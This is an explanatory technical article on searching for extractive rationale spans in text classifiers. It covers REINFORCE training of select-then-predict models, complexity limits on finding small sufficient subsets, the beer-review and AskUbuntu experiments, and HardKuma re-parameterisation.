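# Searching for rationale spans: reinforcement learning, re-parameterisation and attribution scores

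## What is a rationale, and why is it hard to search for one?

In natural language processing, a rationale is a short part of a text that is enough on its own for a model to make its prediction about that text. Interest in rationales grew as neural networks came to dominate text classification, because these networks are accurate but their inner workings give people almost nothing they can check. A rationale gives them a readable piece of the document to check alongside the predicted label. The rationales discussed here are extractive, meaning they consist of words copied from the input rather than a newly written explanation.

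The usual example is a beer review. On the website BeerAdvocate, users describe a beer and also rate its appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) includes a review whose writer gave five stars for appearance and four for smell. The review covers the writer's expectations, then the beer's colour, carbonation and aroma. The phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" is enough to justify the appearance rating, and a model that predicts five stars for appearance should be able to identify that phrase.

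A mask records such a choice as a list with a one for each selected word and a zero for every other word. The share of ones is the selection rate. In the design that Lei and colleagues introduced, a selector model reads the whole review and chooses the mask, and a predictor model predicts the rating from the selected words alone. Together they form a select-then-predict model. Under joint training, both parts learn together from the ratings, without labels showing which words the selector should choose.

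Papers use different names for these parts. Lei and colleagues call the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, call the two parts an extractor and a classifier. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, use the same terms and add a third network, the support model, which only computes importance scores from the full text.

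A rationale has to be sufficient, meaning that the selected words alone must lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. (In training, Lei and colleagues compare the prediction with the reviewer's actual rating, a slightly different test.) A sufficient rationale can still omit relevant information. The beer reviewer also remarks on the limited carbonation "from the look of it", and a rationale without this remark may still yield the right number of stars. Comprehensiveness, which Jain and colleagues credit to Yu and colleagues (2019), is the stricter requirement that a rationale contain all the relevant information.

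A rationale is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. It can be one without the other. Suppose a model predicts the look rating from the praise of the aroma, because people who like one thing about a beer tend to like the rest. The phrase about the ruby colour would then be a plausible but unfaithful rationale. The words about caramel would be faithful, though most readers would find them odd. The select-then-predict design makes the rationale faithful in one respect, since the predictor receives no other text. But the selector receives the whole review, so its choice can depend on text that the rationale leaves out.

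### Counting the candidates

The reviews in the beer data average 144.9 words. A review of 145 words has 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, or about 4.5 × 10⁴³. Limiting the length of the rationale still leaves too many to score one by one. For the appearance aspect, the selectors of Lei and colleagues kept 13 or 14 per cent of the words, or about 19 words in a review of this size. There are about 2.8 × 10²³ ways to pick exactly 19 words out of 145, and a computer that scored a million of these a second would need almost nine billion years.

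If the selected words must form a single unbroken span, only 10,585 candidates remain, and only 127 of them are exactly 19 words long. With two separate phrases the count rises to about 18 million, and with three to about 12 billion. The count grows so quickly because the selection can start and stop anywhere, and each additional phrase multiplies the number of candidates by several hundred or more. But allowing only a single span would be a harsh restriction, because a reviewer may mention the colour in the second sentence and the foam in the last.

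Scoring even 127 spans per review takes a lot of computation during training. Lei and colleagues used training sets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for a single aspect. With 80,000 reviews, scoring every span takes about ten million runs of the predictor in each pass through the data, compared with 80,000 for an ordinary classifier. The scores also become outdated as the predictor learns. Early in training, it has not yet learned what "ruby" implies about a rating, so the best phrase in the review may score no better than a random one, and a search that settled on a span at that stage could choose the wrong one.

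### The expected cost, and where the gradient stops

Lei and colleagues express what they want from a mask as a cost. For a review x of n words with true rating y, and a mask z = (z₁, …, zₙ), the cost is

cost(z, x, y) = (pred(z, x) − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here pred(z, x) is the rating that the predictor gives to the selected words, and the squared error represents sufficiency. The weight λ₁ sets the penalty for each selected word. Without it, as Bastings and colleagues point out, nothing would stop the selector from keeping the entire text, which would leave an ordinary classifier. The last term, the contiguity penalty, grows with every switch between selected and unselected words, so it discourages scattered masks without ruling them out. One phrase in the middle of a review has two switches, whereas 19 scattered words can have 38.

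The selector does not commit itself to one mask in training. It defines a probability p(z | x) for every mask, in the simplest version by giving each word its own probability of selection and drawing the words independently. Joint training then looks for the selector and predictor parameters that minimise the expected cost over the training set D:

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ∈ D Σ_z p(z | x) · cost(z, x, y)

The inner sum runs over all 2ⁿ masks. With independent draws, the two penalty terms are easy to compute. The expected number of selected words is the sum of the individual probabilities, and the expected number of switches follows from the probabilities of neighbouring pairs. The expected squared error cannot in general be split up this way, because a neural predictor combines words, so that "pleasant", for example, has a different effect after "not". Computing it exactly therefore generally requires running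 the predictor on every mask.

Ordinary gradient training does not work with the obvious shortcut of drawing one mask at random, because sampling blocks the gradient to the selector. In gradient training, the program uses the chain rule to work backwards through each operation and calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the cost. It then shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the cost. If a word has selection probability 0.60, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.30, and selects the word because 0.30 is below 0.60. If the probability rises to 0.61, the same random number still selects the word, so the cost does not change. The sampled value is therefore a step function of the probability, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has no derivative. Because the chain rule multiplies by this zero slope, the gradient gives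 no indication of whether 0.60 was too high or too low.

The expected cost is a smooth function of the selection probabilities. For a single word with selection probability p, it equals p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₀, where c₁ is the cost with the word and c₀ the cost without it. Its derivative is c₁ − c₀, so p should go up whenever the word lowers the cost. Computing the gradient exactly requires both costs for one word and 2ⁿ costs for n words. The blocked gradient affects only the selector, because once the mask is fixed, the cost is an ordinary differentiable function of the predictor's parameters, and averaging over a few sampled masks gives a usable gradient.

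### What complexity theory says about the smallest subset

A search can be easy even when it has a huge number of candidates. Sorting 145 numbers means finding one order among 145 factorial, but any computer can do it almost instantly because the problem has a structure that the algorithm can exploit. Complexity theorists have studied whether the search for a small sufficient subset has such a structure in the case of sufficient reasons, which are close relatives of rationales. A sufficient reason is a set of input features that fixes the model's output whatever values the remaining features take.

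Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked how hard it is to decide whether a sufficient reason of at most k features exists, for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. For a perceptron, a linear model with a threshold, this takes polynomial time, because one can rank the features by how strongly each pushes towards the given output and check whether the top k suffice. For decision trees the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. For multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward neural networks, it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most theorists believe is harder still. The extra difficulty comes from checking whether a given subset suffices in a network, which requires ruling out every setting of the other features that would change the output and is already coNP-complete.

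The perceptron result is relevant to taking rationales from importance scores because, in a linear model, ranking the features solves the problem exactly. No quickly computed ranking can do the same for every neural network, unless widely held assumptions of complexity theory are wrong.

Finding a small rationale is still hard when the requirement is relaxed. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the output stay the same with probability at least δ when the features outside the rationale take random values. The problem is then complete for NP^PP, where the NP part comes from searching through subsets and the PP part from calculating a probability exactly. Sampling can estimate the probability well enough if borderline cases do not matter, so the PP part of the difficulty is largely theoretical. The search,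 however, is hard even to approximate. For d features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above zero, unless P = NP. Returning the whole input already achieves a factor of d, so such an algorithm can guarantee little improvement over making no selection.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) confirm this difficulty for explanations of single predictions by showing that no bounded approximation is possible, even under very simple assumptions. They also find that the problem becomes tractable in several settings when one set of features has to work on average across all inputs. This helps little with text, because the same word positions would have to matter in every review.

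*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) gives the version closest to a masked review. It sets the removed features to one fixed baseline value, much as a program blanks out the unselected words. Checking a subset then takes a single run of the network, and all the difficulty lies in the search. Finding the smallest subset is still NP-complete, and approximating its size to within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for any ε above zero.

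These theorems constrain a trained selector less than they may seem to. They describe the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, and trained networks and ordinary beer reviews need not resemble the contrived networks and inputs in the proofs. The theorems also assume a fixed network, whereas joint training changes the predictor as well as the selector and can move the predictor towards functions for which a few words suffice.

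Bassan and colleagues note that the limits do not directly govern how long heuristics take, and they supply some evidence that learning can replace search. They trained a network to output a label together with a score for each word, ran it again with the low-scoring words blanked out, and penalised it when the label changed. On film reviews from IMDB, the network kept 29 per cent of the words, and the label stayed the same in 98 per cent of test cases when the rest were blanked out. Producing a subset took about a thousandth of a second. SIS, an existing search method that they applied to a conventionally trained network, took 15 seconds per review to reach the same degree of sufficiency, but kept only 23 per cent of the words. These figures come from two different networks, so they do not compare the methods alone. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

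The theorems do exclude a general guarantee that a mask is the shortest possible. A selector may return a short mask that works, but no known efficient method can certify, for every network and every text, that no shorter mask would also work.

### From exact search to sampling

Researchers used sampling in place of exhaustive search before neural rationales existed. In *A Joint Model of Text and Aspect Ratings for Sentiment Summarization*, Titov and McDonald (2008) set out to collect the passages in hotel reviews that support each rating, such as everything guests wrote about the rooms. Their statistical model assigns every word to a topic and ties one topic to each rated aspect. In its simplest form, the model can use only the words in an aspect's topic to predict that aspect's rating, so the assignment works as a mask, and the ratings are the only supervision.

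Exact inference was intractable here too, so Titov and McDonald used Gibbs sampling. This method redraws the assignment of one word at a time while holding the others fixed, and over many rounds it settles into assignments that fit both the text and the ratings. They ran 700 rounds on 10,000 TripAdvisor reviews.

In 5,250 of those reviews, the ratings for service, location and rooms were identical, so words about one aspect predicted the ratings for the others nearly as well. The final model therefore extends the simplest form with a score computed from the whole review, and the topic's words only correct that score. This improves the topics, but the prediction then depends on more than the selected words, whereas a select-then-predict model would use only those words.

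Three strategies for neural models followed. Lei and colleagues sample masks from the selector and use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, to make masks with low training loss more probable. Bastings and colleagues replace the zero-or-one draw with a draw from HardKuma, a distribution that can still produce exact zeros and ones but lets gradients through. Jain and colleagues drop joint training. Their method, FRESH, takes importance scores from an already trained full-text model, turns the high-scoring words into rationales, and trains a separate predictor on them.

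## How does reinforcement learning guide the search?

Lei and colleagues avoid the sum over all masks by drawing a few masks from the selector and scoring only those. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. Here the action is a complete mask and the reward is the negative of its cost. With two sampled masks per review, one pass through 80,000 reviews takes 160,000 runs of the predictor, whereas scoring every 19-word span would take about ten million.

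### The selector as a tagger

The selector is a tagger, a model that labels every word of a text. It has two labels, 1 for "keep" and 0 for "drop". It contains two recurrent networks, which read the text word by word and update a running summary called the hidden state. One network reads from left to right and the other from right to left, so the two hidden states at any word together cover the whole review. A final layer turns them into a number s, the logit, which the logistic function converts into a selection probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A logit of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and larger logits give probabilities closer to 1.

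In the simpler version of the selector, the program draws each word's zero or one separately, so the probability of a mask is a product:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x) · … · p(zₙ | x)

Lei and colleagues call this independent selection. The draws are independent, but each word's probability depends on its context, so "nice" can have a high probability in a sentence about the beer's colour and a low one in a sentence about its taste.

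Independent draws cannot coordinate with each other. Suppose that "ruby" and "red-amber" stand side by side and each has a probability of 0.5. Half of all draws then keep one of the two words and drop the other, which splits the phrase. The recurrent version of the selector fixes this with an additional recurrent layer that keeps track of the choices made so far:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · … · p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

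Because each choice can now depend on earlier ones, the selector can keep "red-amber" with probability 0.95 if it has just kept "ruby" and 0.05 if it has not, so only one draw in twenty splits the phrase. The selector can also skip a word that repeats an earlier choice. The extra layer has 30 hidden units, compared with 200 in the other layers, and raises the number of parameters from 323,000 to 358,000.

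The predictor is another recurrent network, and it outputs a rating after the last selected word. Both models use the recurrent convolution (RCNN), a type of recurrent unit that Lei and his co-authors had developed earlier. It gathers features from combinations of words that need not be adjacent. Lei's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2017), gives "not nearly as good" as an example of a phrase that needs this.

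Before any joint training, Lei and colleagues tested the predictor on the full text. With ratings rescaled from 0–5 stars to 0–1, its mean squared error was 0.0087, which corresponds to a typical error of just under half a star. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, had a mean squared error of 0.0094. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that used single words and word pairs, had an error of 0.0100 even with six times as much data.

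### What the penalties do to a mask

The loss for a mask is the squared error of the predicted rating plus the length penalty and the contiguity penalty. In the beer experiment, Lei and colleagues set λ₁, the penalty for each selected word, to between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂, the penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words, to twice λ₁. They tuned λ₁ by hand until the selector kept a reasonable amount of text, because no term in the loss directly fixes the selection rate.

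In an example from Lei's thesis, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look. The rationale for that rating includes two phrases, "pours ridiculously clear with tons of carbonation" and "this is a real good lookin' beer", which together have 14 words and four switches. At λ₁ = 0.0003, the penalty is 0.0042 for the words and 0.0024 for the switches, or 0.0066 in total. The same number of words scattered singly through the review would have 28 switches and a penalty of 0.021. Keeping all of a 145-word review would bring a penalty of about 0.0435. The difference between the penalties for the full review and the two phrases is 0.037, which equals the squared error of a prediction that is almost one star off. The penalties can therefore outweigh a substantial loss of accuracy, so training with them favours short selections.

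The contiguity penalty matters most for the independent selector, which has no other way to form phrases. The penalty trains the selector to give neighbouring words similar probabilities close to 0 or 1, because probabilities near 0.5 produce many switches between selecting and skipping words.

Lei and colleagues compute both penalties on the sampled masks, although the expected penalties have a simple formula when the draws are independent. Using samples allows the loss to be any number that a program can calculate from a finished mask, even if it is not differentiable with respect to the mask.

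### Deriving the gradient

The remaining problem is how to improve the selector when a random draw separates it from the cost. The solution is an identity that turns the gradient of the expected cost into an average over sampled masks. Let φ stand for the parameters of the selector and θ for those of the predictor. For one review, the gradient with respect to φ starts out as

∇φ Σ_z p(z | x) · cost(z, x, y) = Σ_z cost(z, x, y) · ∇φ p(z | x)

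The gradient applies only to p because, once a mask is fixed, its cost depends on the predictor and on the true rating but not on φ. This expression is exact, but a program cannot estimate it by drawing masks from the selector. An average over draws weights each mask by its probability, and here the weight is the gradient of the probability, which can be negative. The next step brings the probability back by multiplying and dividing by it:

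= Σ_z cost(z, x, y) · [∇φ p(z | x) / p(z | x)] · p(z | x)

The division is safe because the logistic function never gives exactly 0 or 1, so every mask has some probability. The derivative of a logarithm is (log f)′ = f′ / f, so the term in square brackets is the gradient of the log-probability:

= Σ_z cost(z, x, y) · ∇φ log p(z | x) · p(z | x)

This sum weights each mask by its probability and is therefore an expected value:

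= E_{z ∼ p(z | x)} [ cost(z, x, y) · ∇φ log p(z | x) ]

To estimate the gradient of the expected loss, the program draws a few masks, multiplies the gradient of each mask's log-probability by the mask's loss, and averages the results. The loss is treated as a plain number, so no gradient needs to pass through the predictor or the draw. The log-probability of a given mask is a smooth function of the logits, so ordinary backpropagation can compute its gradient. With recurrent selection, the log-probability is a sum of one term per word, each conditional on the earlier choices, and the same formula applies.

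The identity is much older than neural rationales and has several names. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists the score function estimator, the likelihood ratio method and REINFORCE. The name REINFORCE comes from Williams (1992), who proved in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* that the average update follows the gradient of the expected reward. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors average out over many draws. A single estimate can still be far off, and *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) describes the method as unbiased under general conditions but prone to high variance.

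The gradient for the predictor is simpler. The selector's probabilities do not depend on θ, so

∇θ Σ_z p(z | x) · cost(z, x, y) = Σ_z p(z | x) · ∇θ cost(z, x, y) = E_{z ∼ p(z | x)} [ ∇θ cost(z, x, y) ]

In the predictor's gradient, the probability already appears as a weight, so there is no need to multiply and divide by it. The program feeds the selected words to the predictor, compares the output with the true rating and backpropagates the squared error, as if those words were the whole review. The two penalties drop out of this gradient because they do not depend on θ. The program uses the same sampled masks to update both models. Lei and colleagues call the procedure a doubly stochastic gradient because it samples both reviews from the training set and masks for each review.

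### One update on three words

Suppose a text has three words, and the selector keeps each one independently, with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. The program samples two masks: 010, which keeps only the middle word and has a loss of 0.3, and 101, which keeps the two outer words and has a loss of 0.9.

The update uses the gradient of each mask's log-probability with respect to the three logits. A kept word contributes log p, whose derivative with respect to that word's logit is 1 − p. A dropped word contributes log(1 − p), whose derivative is −p. Both derivatives equal z − p, where z is 1 for a kept word and 0 for a dropped one. Williams derived this formula for networks of units that output zero or one.

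| | First word | Middle word | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection probability p | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Mask 010: z − p | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Multiplied by its cost, 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| Mask 101: z − p | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Multiplied by its cost, 0.9 | 0.72 | −0.63 | 0.45 |
| Average of the two | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.15 |

Gradient descent moves each logit against the gradient, so the logit of the middle word goes up and the other two go down. With a step size of 1 (much larger than is usual in practice), the probabilities change from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 to about 0.15, 0.75 and 0.46. The probability of the low-loss mask 010 rises from 28 to 34 per cent, and that of the high-loss mask 101 falls from 3 per cent to under 2.

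The first sample alone would have had the opposite effect. Its gradient is (−0.06, 0.09, −0.15), so a descent step lowers the logit of the middle word and raises the other two. The probability of 010 would have dropped from 28 to about 25 per cent, even though 010 was the better mask. All the costs are positive, so the update makes every sampled mask less likely, and good masks become more probable only because the update lowers the probability of bad ones more.

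If every mask had the same cost c, the expected gradient would be c times the sum of ∇φ p(z | x) over all masks. This sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so only differences in cost affect the gradient on average. For a one-word text, the program keeps the word with probability p and records a gradient of c₁(1 − p), or drops it with probability 1 − p and records −c₀p. The expected value is p(1 − p)(c₁ − c₀). This has the same sign as c₁ − c₀, the exact derivative with respect to p, and the extra factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic function.

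The two samples in the example were also unusually informative. The selector would draw 101 only three times in a hundred, and most pairs of draws would contain no such clear contrast. All words in a mask also share one cost. If only the middle word is useful and the program draws 011, the last word receives the same credit as the middle word, and only further draws can show which of them is useful. With 145 words this takes many draws, and Jain and colleagues attribute high variance partly to the difficulty of exploring so many possible rationales. Williams's general form of the update subtracts a baseline from the reward, which is one of several ways to reduce the variance. Lei and colleagues mention such techniques only as a possible extension.

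### The beer data and why most of it had to go

The reviews come from McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), who collected 1,586,259 BeerAdvocate reviews of about 66,000 beers for *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. Each review has an overall rating and one for each of the four aspects. To test whether a model can find the text about a given aspect, they also needed each sentence labelled with the aspect it discusses. They first hired crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose labels matched their own only about 30 per cent of the time. Two people who had passed a short quiz about beer then independently labelled the same 1,000 reviews. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lei and colleagues used 994 of the labelled reviews as their test set, and did not use the sentence labels to train the selector or the predictor.

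The ratings in the full data were a poor source of supervision because they tend to be correlated, as in Titov and McDonald's hotel reviews. The average correlation between two ratings was 63.5 per cent, and between taste and the overall rating it was 79.1 per cent. A selector that picks the aroma sentence for the appearance rating therefore receives only a small penalty.

Lei and colleagues therefore chose reviews in which the aspect ratings were less correlated. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its rating from the other four. They then picked the reviews with the largest prediction errors and kept adding more until the correlation within the selected subset rose sharply. A review that gives a beer five stars for look and two for aroma would typically pass this filter. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, or between 5 and 6 per cent of the data, and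 they used 10,000 of them as a development set. Taste's correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50 per cent, so they left taste out and reported results for appearance, smell and palate.

The method needs no annotated rationales, but the filter needs ratings for the other aspects, so someone with only one label per document could not use it. The filter also weakens the misleading correlations, so the experiment does not show that the selector would find the right sentences in unfiltered reviews. Lei and colleagues expected that training on those reviews would confuse the model.

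### How precise were the selected words?

Precision here is the share of selected words that lie in a sentence about the target aspect. Lei and colleagues compared their two selectors with the SVM and an attention model at similar selection rates. They took the words and word pairs with the highest weights from the SVM. The attention model is a network that gives each word a weight, with all weights adding up to 1, and predicts from the weighted average of the hidden states. They took the words with the largest attention weights as its rationale.

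| Precision (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Independent selector | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Words selected (%) | 13–14 | 7 | 7 |

The recurrent selector outperforms attention by about 16 points for appearance, 7 for smell and 15 for palate. Bastings and colleagues replicated the result by reimplementing the method, and obtained 94.8, 95.1 and 80.5 per cent at nearly the same selection rates.

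The comparison with attention is somewhat uneven. The penalties train the selector to capture all the useful information in a few words, but the attention model isn't trained to make a short selection. Its hidden states also mix information from several words, so a large weight on one word may reflect information from its neighbours. The figures are better evidence for Lei and colleagues' conclusion that modelling the selection directly helps than for the claim that attention gives the most weight to the wrong words.

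The recurrent and independent selectors differ by only one or two points. Only the recurrent selector can coordinate its choices across words, but coordination matters less as training pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, because nearly certain draws rarely split a phrase. That may be why the independent selector does almost as well.

Sentence-level labels make this a lenient test. In the thesis example, one sentence reads "the aroma is kind of bubblegum-like and grainy". A mask that kept only "the aroma is kind of" would have a precision of 100 per cent for smell, the same as one that kept "bubblegum-like and grainy", although the first phrase contains no opinion and a reader could not tell the rating from it. Precision also does not measure what the mask leaves out, so a selector that finds one of three relevant remarks can score as well as one that finds all three.

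The format of many reviews also makes the right sentences easier to find. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), a later study that used the same data, notes that reviewers often begin the part on appearance with "appearance:" or "a:" and the part on aroma with "smell:" or "nose:". The selector reads the whole review, so it can use these headings to locate the relevant part even if it never selects them. Locating that part would be harder in texts without headings.

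We have to use prediction error to judge whether the rationale is sufficient, because precision does not measure this. Lei and colleagues trained the recurrent version on 220,000 reviews to predict all the aspects at once, and varied the penalty weights to change the share of words it selected. With only a small share of the words, its error came close to that of the best full-text predictor. This is good evidence that short rationales can carry most of the information about the ratings. But the precision figures come from separate models trained on the filtered subsets, so the two results do not describe the same rationales.

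### The first epochs

Lei and colleagues plotted the precision for smell after each epoch, or pass through the training data. Precision was low for both selectors during the first few epochs, which they describe as exploration, and then rose to a high level. The recurrent selector generally reached that level sooner, but the two ended with similar precision.

One would expect this slow start from the form of the update. At first the predictor hasn't learned which words go with which ratings, so a mask with the aroma sentence has about the same squared error as a mask with any other sentence. Only the penalties differ reliably between masks, and they favour short, unbroken selections regardless of content. The predictor has to learn from these poorly chosen words before its error becomes useful for training the selector. Once it has learned that "skunky" goes with a low smell rating, masks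 that contain such words have a lower loss, so the selector draws them more often and the predictor gets better text to learn from.

If the predictor adapts to uninformative words early in training, this feedback can also reinforce the selector's choice of those words, which may lead to degeneration. In the beer experiment, both selectors recovered from poor starts. Lei and colleagues chose which epoch to keep using the value of the training objective on the development set, so their choice did not depend on the sentence labels.

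*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) later used the model with the same selector, predictor and joint training, but sampled the masks with the Gumbel trick, a form of re-parameterisation, to make convergence faster and more stable.

### Finding similar questions on AskUbuntu

The second experiment has no aspect ratings. It uses AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, and the task is to find earlier questions with the same meaning as a new one. Lei had already worked on this task in *Semi-supervised Question Retrieval with Gated Convolutions* (2015), which explains that selection should help because questions are often long and full of details unrelated to the problem. Some earlier systems used only the titles for this reason, but a title can omit something essential, such as that the user wants to install Ubuntu from a USB drive.

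The data contain 167,000 questions and 16,000 pairs that users had marked as similar. The predictor outputs a vector for each question instead of a rating. Training makes the vectors of a marked pair more similar than those of unrelated questions, and the selector's objective includes the resulting loss. The rest of the method stays the same because REINFORCE only requires a number for each mask.

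In the evaluation, the model ranks 20 candidates for each query question, and Lei and colleagues report mean average precision. For each query, this measure averages the precision at the position of every truly similar question. If the similar questions are ranked first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and their average is 0.75. The final figure is the mean over all queries, as a percentage.

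| Text used | Words kept (%) | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 10.1 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Full body | 89.9 | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Independent selector, short | 9.7 | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| Independent selector, longer | 19.7 | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Recurrent selector, short | 11.6 | 56.1 | 54.6 |
| Recurrent selector, longer | 32.8 | 56.5 | 55.6 |

The recurrent selector scored 54.6 on the test set with 11.6 per cent of the words, about seven or eight per question, while the full body scored 53.0. Dropping the rest of the text therefore did no harm and may have helped a little. However, the development and test sets together have only 400 queries, Lei and colleagues give no significance test, and the longer independent run scored slightly below the full body.

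Titles did much better on the test set, at 60.0. Lei and colleagues treat the title as an upper bound because it is the asker's own short summary of the question. They describe their best result, 56.5, as close to the titles' score, but that figure comes from the development set. The same run scored 55.6 on the test set, 4.4 points below the titles.

The selector's input included the title, which makes up about a tenth of the words. The selector could therefore have chosen a mask that kept only the title and was almost the same length as the short rationales, but sampling did not lead it to that mask. The title-only mask would have scored only 0.4 points higher than the short recurrent run on the development set, so the training signal in its favour may have been weak.

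In the examples that Lei and colleagues print, the selector sometimes selected text from the body, which is understandable. Several of its rationales contain error messages, such as the one Ubuntu displays when it will not mount a hibernated Windows partition. Users seldom put these messages in the title, but two people who paste the same message probably have the same problem.

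## How does re-parameterisation let gradients pass through the selection?

With REINFORCE, the selector learns from a single number for each mask, the loss, which all the words share. Backpropagation through the predictor gives each word its own gradient, which shows how the loss would change if that word's input became slightly stronger or weaker. These gradients can't reach the selector if each mask value is drawn as either 0 or 1. Bastings and colleagues therefore let mask values fall anywhere from 0 to 1, with exact zeros and ones still common, and compute them so that the gradients continue into the selector.

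Re-parameterisation separates the random part of a draw from the part that depends on the model. The program draws noise from a fixed distribution, then uses a formula to calculate the sample from the noise and the selector's outputs. For a given noise value, the sample is a function of those outputs, so the chain rule applies. The formula needs a nonzero slope for many noise values. It must also return exact zeros for others, because otherwise every word would reach the predictor to some extent.

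Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, had met the same requirement when pruning neural networks. They multiplied each weight by a random gate and trained the gates so that many became exactly zero. To make such a gate, they took a continuous variable between 0 and 1, stretched its range slightly past both ends, then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. They applied this method to the binary concrete (or Gumbel-softmax) distribution and named the result Hard Concrete. Bastings and colleagues did the same with the Kumaraswamy distribution to get HardKuma.

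### From noise to a mask value

A Kumaraswamy variable lies strictly between 0 and 1, and two positive numbers, a and b, control the shape of its distribution. With a = b = 1, all values are equally likely. With both below 1, most draws land near 0 or near 1, and with both above 1 they cluster around a single peak. The probability that a draw is at most k is

F(k; a, b) = 1 − (1 − kᵃ)ᵇ

Bastings and colleagues chose the Kumaraswamy distribution partly because it behaves much like the better-known beta distribution. Its practical advantage over the beta is that the formula can be solved for k, which sampling requires.

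The selector is again a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, but it now outputs a pair (a, b) for each word instead of a single logit. The program then computes the mask value h in four steps:

u ~ Uniform(0, 1)

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = l + (r − l) · k, with l < 0 and r > 1

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The second line is the inverse of F. It treats u as a percentile and returns the value there, so k follows the Kumaraswamy distribution with the word's own a and b. The third line stretches the range of k from (0, 1) to (l, r), and the last line clips the result to between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the word's vector by h before the predictor reads it, so a word with h = 0 becomes a vector of zeros.

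Clipping gives the two endpoints positive probability. The stretched value t is at or below 0 exactly when k is at most −l/(r − l), and it is at or above 1 when k is at least (1 − l)/(r − l). Therefore

P(h = 0) = F(−l/(r − l); a, b)

P(h = 1) = 1 − F((1 − l)/(r − l); a, b)

For a word with a = b = 0.5 and the bounds l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, the two thresholds for k are 1/12 and 11/12. The probability of an exact zero is 1 − √(1 − √(1/12)), or about 0.157, and the probability of an exact one is √(1 − √(11/12)), or about 0.206. The remaining 0.637 is the probability of a value strictly between zero and one. *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions*, a 2021 theoretical paper on such variables, calls them mixed because they are partly discrete and partly continuous.

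The table follows three noise values through the steps. Its last column repeats the calculation after a small increase in a.

| Noise u | k | Stretched value t | Mask value h | h if a rises to 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 | 1 |

*Stabilizing the Kumaraswamy Distribution* (2024) found that implementations of the inverse formula in all the main automatic differentiation libraries lose precision when they subtract two nearly equal numbers, and that the error can grow until the program returns an infinite value. Rewriting the unstable terms fixes this. With these bounds, HardKuma sets every k below 1/12 to zero, so small errors there don't change the mask, but an infinite value can still spoil a gradient.

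### Which draws carry a gradient

The gradient of the prediction loss with respect to a is a product of four factors:

∂loss/∂a = ∂loss/∂h · ∂h/∂t · ∂t/∂k · ∂k/∂a

The first factor comes from the predictor. The third is the constant r − l, here 1.2, and the last comes from differentiating the inverse formula. The second factor, the slope of the clipping function, is 1 when t is between 0 and 1 and 0 when t is outside that range. The slope is undefined at exactly 0 and 1, but t equals either value with probability zero.

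With u = 0.5, raising a by 0.01 raises the mask value h by about 0.008. If strengthening this word's vector lowers the predictor's loss, gradient descent increases a. With u = 0.1 or 0.9, the same increase in a changes t but not h, so the prediction loss provides no gradient for this word. In the example, the gradient is missing in about 36 per cent of draws.

The missing gradients do not distort training with HardKuma. Its mask value leaves 0 gradually, so the draws that land between 0 and 1 capture the whole effect of a change in a or b on the expected loss. With the zero-or-one draw, missing gradients do distort training, because the mask value jumps from 0 to 1 and the derivative does not capture that jump.

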